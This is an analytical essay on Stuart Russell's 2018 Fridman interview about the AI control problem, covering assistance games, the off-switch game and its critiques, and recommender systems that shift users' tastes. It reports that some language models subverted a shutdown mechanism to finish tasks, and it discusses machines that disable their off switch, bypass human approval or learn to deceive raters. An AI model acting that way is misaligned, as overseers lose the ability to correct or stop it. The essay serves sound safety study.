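# Stuart Russell's 2018 interview with Lex Fridman on the AI control problem

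## The interview and the argument against fixed objectives

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the field's main textbooks. In December 2018 he talked for 86 minutes with Lex Fridman, then a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). About half of the conversation was about the control problem, which is how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Featured in MIT Interview* (2018), a short notice from Russell's research group, is dated 9 December. The recording, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell*, was part of Fridman's MIT course on artificial general intelligence and also episode 9 of his podcast.

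For the first 36 minutes Russell and Fridman mostly discussed games and self-driving cars. Russell had written a chess program as a schoolboy and later an Othello program that could beat him. He said chess programs did not frighten him because they are "not in the taking over the world business" (about 14:10), though he did see them as a step in that direction. He said AI advances by removing, one at a time, the assumptions that make problems easy, such as the assumption that the program can see the whole board (16:00). Driving removes the assumption that the other player's goal is known. In chess the opponent wants to win, but a self-driving car has to work out whether the driver ahead means to turn left or has forgotten to switch off the signal (28:20). Russell's Berkeley colleague Anca Dragan studied such encounters as games between the car and the people around it. In one case the car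 backed up a little at a stop sign to show the other drivers that they should go first, a signal nobody had programmed (32:00). When the talk reached the control problem, Russell proposed removing one more assumption, that the machine knows what it is supposed to achieve.

Fridman is a sympathetic interviewer who seldom presses an objection after Russell has answered it. Russell himself raises several of the sceptical arguments, quoting other AI researchers to rebut them. Anyone who wants the best case against him will also need other sources.

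### What goes wrong with a fixed objective

Fridman raised the control problem at 36:42. Shortly afterwards he asked whether Russell worried more about superintelligent AI or about very powerful AI out of line with human values. Russell's main concern was machines that pursue objectives other than ours, and he traced this problem to the way researchers had thought about AI since the beginning (38:47). They build an optimising machine and give it an objective, which it then optimises. Russell later named this approach the "standard model", a term which his 2019 book *Human Compatible* popularised.

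Russell's first illustration was King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold (39:16). The gods, who stand for the machine in Russell's version, gave him exactly that. His food, drink and family turned to gold, and he died in misery and starvation. Russell added the genie who grants three wishes, the third of which is always used to undo the first two. He then discussed Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned in the 1950s to play better than Samuel did. The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw in it how people might lose control, and warned that we had to be certain that the purpose we put into a machine is the purpose we really desire. Russell said the problem is that "we can't do that" (40:49).

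Fridman asked whether Russell meant that putting our values on paper is impossible or only very difficult. Russell conceded that it might be possible in theory, but said it is extremely unlikely in practice that we could "specify correctly in advance the full range of concerns of humanity" (41:10). His argument therefore depends only on the practical claim that the list of concerns is too long to write down without a mistake, and on the observation that an optimiser will sacrifice whatever the list leaves out, as Midas lost his food because his wish did not mention it. Russell said that people had put wrong objectives into machines "lots of times" (42:00), but he did not go through the cases.

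Russell argued that if an objective can be wrong, a machine should never take the one it receives "as gospel truth" (42:09). A machine that does so will conclude that whatever serves the objective is correct, even if people jump up and down and shout that it is about to destroy the world. He later repeated that a system that believes it knows the objective "has no incentive to listen to us anymore" (1:14:46). It may also acquire resources or defend itself against interference, because both raise the chance of success.

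The disaster requires both conditions. A machine that ignored protests would do no harm if its objective were complete, and people could still correct an incomplete objective if the machine treated protests as evidence of a mistake. Russell thought the first condition could not be fixed and worked on the second. He also thought the fault was much older than AI and extended well beyond it. Statisticians minimise a loss function, control engineers minimise a cost function and operations researchers maximise a reward. In each case, someone outside the system supplies the function, which is taken as given in the mathematics. Russell said all these disciplines had set themselves "the wrong problem" (43:00).

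### A machine that does not know the goal

Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what it should maximise and to let it learn from what people do. Fridman liked the phrase "teach machines humility", which Russell explained as meaning that the machines "know that they don't know what it is they're supposed to be doing" (43:33). When somebody tells such a machine to stop, it learns that an action it thought reasonable was not. It stops because it is trying to do what people really want, and the order is information about that. The off-switch game, a small mathematical model that Russell and his colleagues had published two years earlier, examines whether the same reasoning holds when the order is to switch off altogether.

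A little before this, at 41:24, Fridman had brought up how people pass values on to one another. Russell agreed that, as we grow up, we learn what matters and what is reasonable to pursue, and Fridman asked whether machines could learn in a similar way. Russell said yes and moved straight on to the danger of putting an objective into a machine, so the comparison got little attention. It holds only in part, because a child adopts the values it learns, and may come to reject those of its parents, while the machine Russell describes learns about our values as facts about us and allows that it may be wrong about them.

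The assistance game puts this description into mathematics. In the version that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, set out, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ, the person's goal, which only the person knows at the start. Together they try to make the following as large as possible:

E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ) ]

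Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, hₜ and rₜ are the actions of the person and the machine, and R is the reward they share. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over everything left to chance. The person knows θ when acting, while the machine has only the history of the game so far, including the person's past actions. The machine gains nothing from praise or from appearing to succeed, since the reward depends on the real goal.

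Russell claimed at 44:32 that once the objective is unknown, familiar tools such as Markov decision processes "become inapplicable". A Markov decision process is the usual model of step-by-step decisions: an agent in some state chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a certain probability. Russell and his co-authors had already qualified this claim in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They noted that an agent in such a process can ignore uncertainty about its reward, because it would behave in exactly the same way if the range of possible rewards were replaced with their average. This stops being true only when the agent can learn more about the reward.

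An assistant booking a train seat might estimate a 60 per cent chance that the traveller wants the window and a 40 per cent chance that the traveller wants the aisle. The right seat scores 1 and the wrong one 0. If the assistant cannot ask, it books the window and scores 0.6 on average. A second assistant, which treats the values of the window and the aisle as fixed at 0.6 and 0.4, would also book the window. If asking is possible but lowers the score by 0.1, the first assistant asks, books the right seat and scores 0.9. The second does not ask, because no answer could change its values. Uncertainty therefore gives a machine a reason to defer only when people's choices can reduce that uncertainty.

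"Inapplicable" is also a little strong because the old framework still applies in an enlarged form, though one that is much harder to compute with. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that, given a fixed description of how the person behaves, finding the machine's best strategy amounts to solving a *partially observable* Markov decision process in which the hidden part of the world is the goal. An early version of the idea, from 2014, was called "hidden-goal MDPs".

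A deeper objection is that θ may not exist. Russell said of human objectives that "they exist, they're within us", though we may be unable to spell them out and "may not even know how we want our future to go" (43:40). *The Specification Trap* (2025) disputes the first half of that statement. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, it argues that some human values may have no common measure. If so, the true utility function (a number for each outcome showing how good it is for someone) that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. A machine in an assistance game can be unsure which utility function a person has, but it has no way to represent the possibility that the person has none.

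Fridman came close to the same point at 45:39, when he suggested that without a given objective, people and machines are "together coming up with an objective", much as a society creates its own meaning. The assistance game instead assumes that people already have goals for the machine to discover, since it fixes θ before the first move. Fridman then turned to the damage that certainty had done in Germany and the Soviet Union, and Russell responded by talking about corporations, without addressing whether goals are discovered or created. The objection weakens any guarantee that rests on the mathematics. It weakens Russell's practical advice much less, because someone with no consistent utility function has even more reason to want a machine that checks before it acts.

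### Arguing machines and moral formulas

At 48:07 Fridman proposed something close to an alternative remedy, asking whether several AI systems, each with a clear fixed objective, could argue with one another as a red team and a blue team do in government. He said that both sides in government are sure of themselves, yet the arrangement seems to work somewhat. He attributed this to the distribution of power, which had forced a kind of humility on people who did not feel humble.

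Russell replied that debate rests on "the idea that you could be wrong" (48:55). Parties absolutely convinced of their objectives would never change their minds, so arguing would be pointless and produce no synthesis. He preferred to see argument as one way to reason under uncertainty. His reply is a sound objection to machines that are supposed to persuade each other, but it does not quite meet Fridman's case, because courtroom advocates need not persuade each other. They address an undecided judge, and the procedure can work even if neither advocate ever has a doubt. Russell could fairly answer that the uncertainty has only moved to the judge. That would still leave room for designs in which the machines have fixed objectives and people remain uncertain, provided that the machines cannot get around the people who decide.

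Russell then turned to utilitarianism, which he had been reading about (49:42). For some 200 years, he said, philosophers had proposed formulas for moral and political decisions, and others had pointed out their consequences. If each person has a utility function and we should maximise the sum, the best policy may be a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. If utility means pleasure, we might as well connect everyone to a heroin drip. Russell granted that nobody in the nineteenth century had put it that way, but he thought the debate was almost exactly the same as the current one about AI. With the wrong formula, he said, machines would work towards an outcome that in retrospect "would be exactly wrong" (51:11). He added that political mistakes at least unfold slowly, so people usually notice them and try something else.

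The parallel supports his claim that intelligent people, even with plenty of time, write down objectives they would hate to see fulfilled. It also exposes a gap in the remedy. A machine that is unsure what one person wants can watch that person, but a machine that serves millions also has to weigh their wishes against each other, and knowing each person's wishes better does not settle whether to add them up, average them or do something else. "The Off-Switch Game" leaves the case of a second human to future work. Near the end of the interview, Russell said he had not found the idea of uncertainty in the objective in much of this literature. His "gut feeling" was that it formed the core of an answer which would need elaborating in many directions (1:23:52).

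### Assistance games in practice

In 2018 the evidence for assistance games consisted of theorems and toy problems, with around ten possible goals and tasks such as collecting lemons on a small grid. Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley group that includes Russell and Dragan, tried a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Only the player can see the plan of the house. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, each of ten possible types, giving more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The pair gains a point for every correct block placed or removed and loses a point for every wrong one.

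Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used trial-and-error learning method, mostly failed at this. Early in training, nearly every guess about the plan was wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the plan and the player's next action, and a search through possible moves, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

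The researchers tested it in houses not used in training, with a simulated player that imitated recordings of real players. The table gives the averages. "Best earlier method" is proximal policy optimisation after the team adjusted its rewards and training.

| Simulated player | Player's building actions | House completed | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 200 | 71% | – |
| With the best earlier method | 191 | 74% | 7% |
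| With AssistanceZero | 158 | 80% | 27% |

Sixteen people then built the same house several times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They were particularly struck by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would often remove the rest by itself.

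This working program behaves as Russell described at 43:58. The experiment shows that inferring a complicated hidden goal from someone's actions is computationally feasible. But the goal was easy in one respect, because it was a definite plan on the participant's screen, and people who do not know what future they want have no such plan. The assistant also had no power that people might have needed to take away from it.

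The paper also contains a small example of the King Midas problem. To help the older method, the team tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, and results improved slightly. They warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may then have a reason to stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

Laidlaw and colleagues offer assistance games as an alternative to the usual training of chatbots. A chatbot first learns to predict large amounts of text and then to imitate good answers. In a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge its answers, a reward function is fitted to their judgements, and the chatbot is trained to give answers with a high reward. This partly meets Russell's complaint, since nobody has to write the objective down, but the chatbot still optimises the learned reward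 as if it were the true objective. People can be fooled into approving of bad answers, so the training can reward deception. Scoring one answer at a time also discourages the chatbot from asking what the user meant. The Minecraft study did not directly compare assistance games with this method. The team found that human feedback of this kind suited the game badly, because it is hard to say whether a single step to the left was helpful, so they used the imitating assistant as a stand-in.

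They leave the application to chatbots as future work. In later theoretical work, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly to both learn near-optimal strategies. AI companies have meanwhile taken a different approach to Russell's starting point, that instructions never cover everything. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks for "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", within the bounds of human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new passage explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people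 intend.

The aim of OpenAI's Model Spec is close to Russell's, but it relies on written guidance and training, with no explicit calculation over possible goals and no theorem about the result. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

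## Why a machine might let itself be switched off

In his first answer to Fridman about the control problem, Russell cited the mathematician Alan Turing. He said Turing had warned in a 1951 radio lecture that thinking machines would very quickly outstrip humanity. Turing had added that with luck we might manage to turn off the power at strategic moments, though our species would still be humbled (37:11). Russell said Turing "was wrong about that", because a sufficiently intelligent machine is "not going to let you switch it off" (37:49).

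Russell was speaking from memory and combined two talks that Turing wrote around 1951. The remark about machines outstripping us comes from *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, and the one about turning off the power comes from a BBC broadcast. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote the broadcast, in which Turing says that people would feel greatly humbled even if they managed to keep machines "in a subservient position", perhaps by cutting the power when it mattered. Turing granted the switch for the sake of argument and did not claim that it would work. In the other talk he expected machines to take control at some stage. Russell's correction is therefore unfair to Turing, though it is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that we can always switch a machine off.

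Fridman asked what Turing meant by "humbled". Russell took it to mean that we would have barely survived, because we happened to reach the switch in time (38:10). In Turing's broadcast, we are humbled because machines outdo us at thinking, even if they stay under control. Later in the interview, Russell attributed the words "We'd be toast" to Turing (1:09:30), but the phrase is Russell's own.

The correction also leaves out that a machine, however intelligent, has a reason to resist being switched off only if resisting helps it achieve something. In his own research, Russell tries to design machines that have no such reason.

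### Fetching the coffee

Some AI researchers have denied that there is a problem, arguing that a machine will not resist being switched off unless somebody deliberately programs it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 article about Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, for this objection. It is a good answer to films in which robots cling to life as people do, because evolution gave animals a fear of death and programmers don't have to give one to computers.

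Russell replied in a 2016 article that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has no separate goal of surviving, but it can't deliver the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way. Disabling the switch slightly improves its chance of success, so an optimiser includes that step in its plan. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had argued more generally in 2008 that self-preservation is a useful step towards most goals.

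The example answers the objection because its robot has no survival instinct. But the argument applies only to a machine that can plan, has information about its switch, and can easily disable it. A chess program can plan, but it has no information about its switch and can't disable it, because it can only make moves on the board. The argument also shows only that a machine may have an incentive to disable its switch, so experiments are needed to find out how often real systems act on that incentive.

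*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes one such experiment, by Schlatter and colleagues. The researchers gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down when they began the next one. Some models let it happen. Others, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the work, which fits Russell's reply. But most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and normally takes precedence over what the user says. The coffee argument doesn't explain why the position of an instruction should matter, so something besides the pursuit of the task probably affected the models' behaviour.

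### The off-switch game

Russell proposes changing the machine's objective so that it no longer gains by resisting shutdown. In the interview he said that an uncertain machine "is going to be deferential to us" (43:58) and briefly explained why. The proof is in the off-switch game, where deference means that the machine proposes an action and accepts the person's decision, even if that decision is to switch it off.

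The machine moves first. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. The action has utility U for the person, which may be positive or negative, and switching off has utility 0. The machine's only aim is to maximize the person's utility, but it does not know U.

| Machine's move | If the person would allow the action | If the person would switch it off |
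|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person allows the action when U is zero or more and otherwise presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with such a person, waiting is never worse for the machine than the best alternative. It is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. If permission comes, the action is good for the person and the machine carries it out. If the person presses the switch, the action was bad, and the machine has avoided doing harm. The advantage of waiting is

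Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

The left-hand term is the average benefit the machine would give up by switching itself off, and the right-hand term is the average harm it would risk by acting at once. The smaller of the two is the gain over the better alternative.

The result depends on the machine treating a press of the switch as evidence about U. A lightning strike that disabled the machine would carry no information about U, so the machine could never do better by waiting for one than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to alter a machine's utility function so that it would accept shutdown. At best, this made the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, whereas the off-switch game gives it a reason to leave the decision to the person.

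*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Russell's 2019 book. A software assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. As far as it can tell, the booking's utility is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that the user approves, and the average utility in those cases is 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 comes from avoiding a 40 per cent chance of a booking with an average utility of −20.

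Neth then makes the assistant more confident that the booking is good, with a utility anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is still better, as the theorem implies, but the gain has shrunk from 8 to 0.5. An assistant certain that the booking was good would gain nothing by asking.

The size of the gain matters because the theorem assumes that asking has no downside. If interrupting the user lowers the payoff by more than 0.5, the confident assistant should book without asking.

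### When people make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not think a machine should always defer to people. They imagined a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and thought it would be irresponsible for the car to give the child an off switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing the right thing.

To cover people who are fallible but less so than a toddler, they gave the person a probability π(U) of allowing the action. They also assumed that the machine's estimate of U follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting becomes

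Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′(U) measures how sharply the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Uncertainty favours deference to the extent that the person's decisions track what is good for them. The machine's confidence, multiplied by the chance of being overruled, counts against deference. When Δ falls below zero, a machine that expects the action to be good does better by acting without asking.

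Designers cannot solve this problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In the paper's calculations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

Neth shows that a small rate of user error can upset the result. Suppose the user answers wrongly with probability ε, refusing a hotel they would like or accepting one they would dislike. For the confident assistant, asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε. Booking at once is worth 40, so the assistant should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent. For the less confident assistant, the threshold is about 31 per cent. The objection is therefore strongest against confident machines, which are also the ones people would most need to stop if the confidence were misplaced.

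An answer can mislead because the machine mishears it, or because the user is lying, bargaining or deceiving themselves. Neth accepts that a machine with good reason to doubt an answer should not follow it, as with the toddler, provided that its starting assumptions about people's preferences, its *prior*, are reasonable. With a strange prior, the same reasoning can lead it to override people who are right. Russell proposed making machines uncertain about the objective because nobody can write down the correct one, but the correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down. Neth borrows another case from Russell's book, a plan that stops climate change but turns the sky permanently orange. A machine that is confident enough in the plan and doubtful enough about our answers goes ahead without asking.

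Continuing to listen to people would not solve this. With ε at 2 per cent, the confident assistant might hear the user refuse and book anyway, because the refusal would be too weak as evidence to change its choice. Asking people for information amounts to leaving the decision to them only if their answers are reliable.

Neth also doubts that every machine would value the information. The theorem is closely related to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Good's proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to revise their beliefs exactly according to probability theory. Exact revision is computationally intractable in general, and an advanced machine would have reason to allow for faults in its own reasoning. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case can also have reason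 to avoid evidence, since evidence sometimes misleads. These possibilities seem less pressing than mistaken answers, which are common in everyday life.

Benavoli and colleagues reached a more favourable result in a version of the game where the machine learns from the person's stated preferences. The machine always stays under supervision if the person is rational, but if the person's rationality is limited, it does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. This supports Russell's central idea, though it shows only that the uncertainty is necessary in the second case, not that it guarantees deference.

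They also found a problem with how companies collect preferences. People who have to choose between two answers they cannot compare may choose differently on different occasions, which makes them look irrational to the machine. Values with no common measure, which already raised doubts about whether a single true objective exists, can therefore also weaken a machine's reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that they cannot rank the options.

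### When the machine has other information

In the original game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this an important limitation. A machine with another source might have an incentive to disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. A capable machine would have many other sources, including everything people have written about what they want.

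The original game also assumes that the person has all the relevant information that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell among the co-authors, dropped this assumption and found that a machine can have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their file-deletion game, an assistant has obtained some code to delete files on the user's computer. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

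| Operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The pair then scores 1 on average over all four cases. They do better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. The user then knows that any code the assistant asks about is new, and still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 7/4.

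Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When the user can see the whole number, the assistant does best by asking about one type of code and running the other without asking. Limited communication can also reduce deference. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without doing worse. An assistant that has all the user's information never needs to defer.

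The assistant in these games acts in the user's interest. But Garber and colleagues were concerned that the payoff may leave out part of what the person cares about, in which case a policy that maximises it may be undesirable. They also left open how often such situations arise outside constructed examples. Still, the result shows that a shared goal and a rational person are not enough to keep the off switch in use, as a simple reading of Russell's claim would suggest. The person also needs to know what the machine knows, or be able to find out from it.

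### What "provably beneficial" can mean

Near the end of the interview, Fridman suggested that Russell, like all good scientists, worried that he could be wrong. "Of course", Russell answered (1:22:52). He said he argued with himself about how an idea could fail, then searched the literature to see whether someone had already proposed or refuted it. He did not say what finding would change his mind, and Fridman did not ask. Russell later helped write the 2024 paper that limits his own theorem, which is better evidence of his openness than his answer was.

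Russell wanted machines to be provably beneficial, meaning that people could prove mathematically, under stated assumptions, that a machine serves those it works for. He said we could not settle for a "hand-wavy" version (1:24:22), because loose definitions leave loopholes that a superintelligent machine would find, as tax evaders find gaps in a badly written law. But he conceded that one can prove a theorem about a theoretical machine and person within a framework that "may not match the real world in some crucial way" (1:25:10).

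The concession is more important than Russell made it sound. A proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but a machine can still behave badly where the assumptions are false. Neth argues that strong assumptions, such as perfect access to people's preferences, support interesting guarantees that may not apply to real machines, while weaker assumptions apply more widely but prove little. Neth does not rule out a set of assumptions that avoids both problems, but nobody has yet found one.

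Russell was nevertheless right to prefer a proof to a loose argument. The off-switch game is precise enough for Neth to calculate that a 1.2 per cent rate of misleading answers can reverse the machine's choice, and for Garber and colleagues to identify which assumption fails when a person lacks information. Nobody could have tested the bare claim that a humble machine will defer in this way. The proof supports only the claim that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept correction when people's decisions are reliable, well informed and easy to obtain.

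Benavoli and colleagues propose to make shutdown less dependent on those conditions by giving shutdown orders absolute priority over the machine's other tasks, so that no amount of success at a task could make up for disobeying one. Their proposal relies on a fixed rule, whereas Russell hoped that deference would follow from uncertainty. They acknowledge that such a preference is hard to learn from data.

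AI developers can also stop a system by halting the computers it runs on. This is closer to Turing's power switch than to Russell's deferential machine, because it does not depend on the model being uncertain about what people want. But it works only if the model cannot prevent the halt, and some AI agents already in use have interfered with their own oversight.

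## Social media, corporations and who should oversee algorithms

Russell based his case on existing systems as well as on machines more capable than people. He argued that corporations and social media feeds were already doing harm in 2018 by optimising for the wrong objective.

### Corporations as optimisers

In reply to Fridman's remark about political certainty, Russell said that, in some people's view, AI systems have already taken over the world "and they call it corporations" (46:52). On this view, a corporation is an algorithmic machine that happens to use people as components. It optimises quarterly profit, which is not the same as human well-being. Russell held corporations primarily responsible for our inability to tackle climate change. He thought government goes wrong in a similar way when people with their own objective take it over.

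The comparison helps to explain how an organisation can do damage that few of its members want. It is too simple as an account of climate policy, because states own many of the largest oil producers and voters often object to higher fuel prices. Russell also passed over an encouraging part of the comparison, which is that people have kept some outside control over companies without making them any less certain that profit is their goal. Legislators tax companies, courts make them pay for damage and regulators can close them down. That control is incomplete, partly because companies lobby the people who exercise it.

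### How a feed can change its readers

Click-through optimisation means choosing what to show people so that they click as often as possible. Russell said the way to maximise clicks is "to modify the people, to make them more predictable" (55:02). The feed moves each person towards the nearest extreme at which their behaviour is easy to predict. Russell granted that the practice sounds reasonable, since nobody wants irrelevant advertisements, and that people might mistake it for a way of matching the feed to their preferences.

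In an invented example, a reader clicks on 50 per cent of moderate articles and, at first, only 40 per cent of extreme ones. Reading one extreme article shifts their tastes, and they then click on 80 per cent of extreme articles. Over ten articles, a moderate feed gets an average of 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 clicks and an extreme feed gets 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6. A system that plans over all ten articles therefore picks the extreme feed, which changes the reader's tastes. A system that maximises only the next click shows a moderate article every time and leaves their tastes unchanged. One article is unrealistically few to shift someone's tastes, but the extreme feed would still get more clicks, 5.2 to 5.0, if the shift took seven.

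Russell's emphasis on predictability needs a small correction. A reader who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing, so the platform profits only from readers who reliably click. The example also shows a gap in his remedy, the assistance game. The person's goal is fixed before the first move, so the theory does not cover a machine that can change the goal it is supposed to serve.

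Russell later worked on this problem with Carroll, Dragan and others. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they simulated users who drift towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one trained only on immediate engagement. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by users' initial tastes, the long-term recommender fell to −0.08 and the short-term one to 1.99, so the long-term recommender had shown users material that they would not have valued at all at the start. Adding a penalty for shifting users' tastes raised the score by initial tastes to 6.21 but lowered engagement to 5.28, so a company that earns its money from engagement has little reason to add one.

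The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, though much less. The invented example suggests how this can happen. If a short-sighted system shows one extreme article by chance, the reader's tastes shift. From then on the system shows only extreme articles, because 80 per cent beats 50, and it reaches the same result as the planner without planning ahead.

None of this shows that real feeds manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and wrote that the extent of the problem in practice "has yet to be measured". They said recommenders had traditionally been short-sighted, but that training them for long-term results was a growing trend. Google engineers described a long-term system in use at YouTube in December 2018, the month of the interview, but most feeds at the time were probably closer to the short-sighted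 kind. The ranking code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2023 also scored posts mainly by how likely they were to draw immediate likes, replies and other reactions. Companies publish too little to establish how far ahead their feeds are now designed to optimise. Even if the software predicts only the next click, a company can select for long-term effects on its users, because its engineers test changes for weeks and keep those that bring people back.

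### What the experiments found

Russell thought there was a reasonable argument that click-through optimisation, among other things, "is contributing to the destruction of democracy" (55:38). The argument requires that feeds affect attitudes, that they radicalise people, and that this radicalisation damages democracy, and the evidence is weaker for each successive claim.

Feed ranking can affect political attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of people on X in July and August 2024. For a week, some participants saw fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and others saw more. Those who saw fewer felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder, by about two points on a 100-point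 scale. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the experiment had 1,256 participants, and the researchers compared the shift to about three years of ordinary change in the United States. The University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026) adds that the effect appeared across political affiliations. The experiment was too short to show whether the change persists. It also tested rankings the researchers designed, so it does not show what X's own algorithm was doing.

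Earlier experiments on the platforms' own algorithms had found much less. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to study more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not change measurably. In a companion study of about 23,000 Facebook users, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut what people saw from like-minded sources by about a third and again found no measurable effect on attitudes. After both teams published their results in 2023, critics pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranking may have been milder than normal.

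A further experiment may explain part of the disagreement. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned about 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on several issues, but those who switched away from it did not move back, apparently because they kept following the activists they had found through it. If feeds have such lasting effects, switching one off for three months will reveal little about what it did over the preceding years. This is close to Russell's claim that the system modifies people, although the experiment found no significant change in hostility between the parties.

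Russell's claim about radicalisation has less support. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked what more than a thousand Americans watched on YouTube in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already held strong racial or gender resentments, and who mostly arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites. Recommendations seldom led other people to these channels. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, so the study does not rule out that Russell's description was more accurate when he gave it.

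No experiment on individual users can settle whether feeds damage democracy, because the harm might come through politicians, newspapers or people who never open the app. Comparisons between countries give some reason to doubt that feeds do. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that over four decades hostility between parties rose steeply in the United States but fell in several other rich countries, where people also use social media. Feeds may still worsen existing divisions. The evidence so far supports Russell's claim that feeds can change people, but not his claim that they force people to the nearest extreme.

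### Speed, scale and the invisible hand

Fridman asked whether people fear the AI version of a bad idea more because things could go wrong so fast (51:21). Russell's answer was mainly about scale. A surgeon who tries a mistaken idea for an operation finds out after three or four patients have died. A drug company makes three or four billion pills and may learn only six months or a year later that they cause heart attacks or cancer. That is why the United States has the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. A programmer can write a loop that runs five billion times, but in 2018 no such agency decided whether code from "a bunch of undergraduates with too much caffeine" could be released to the public (53:56).

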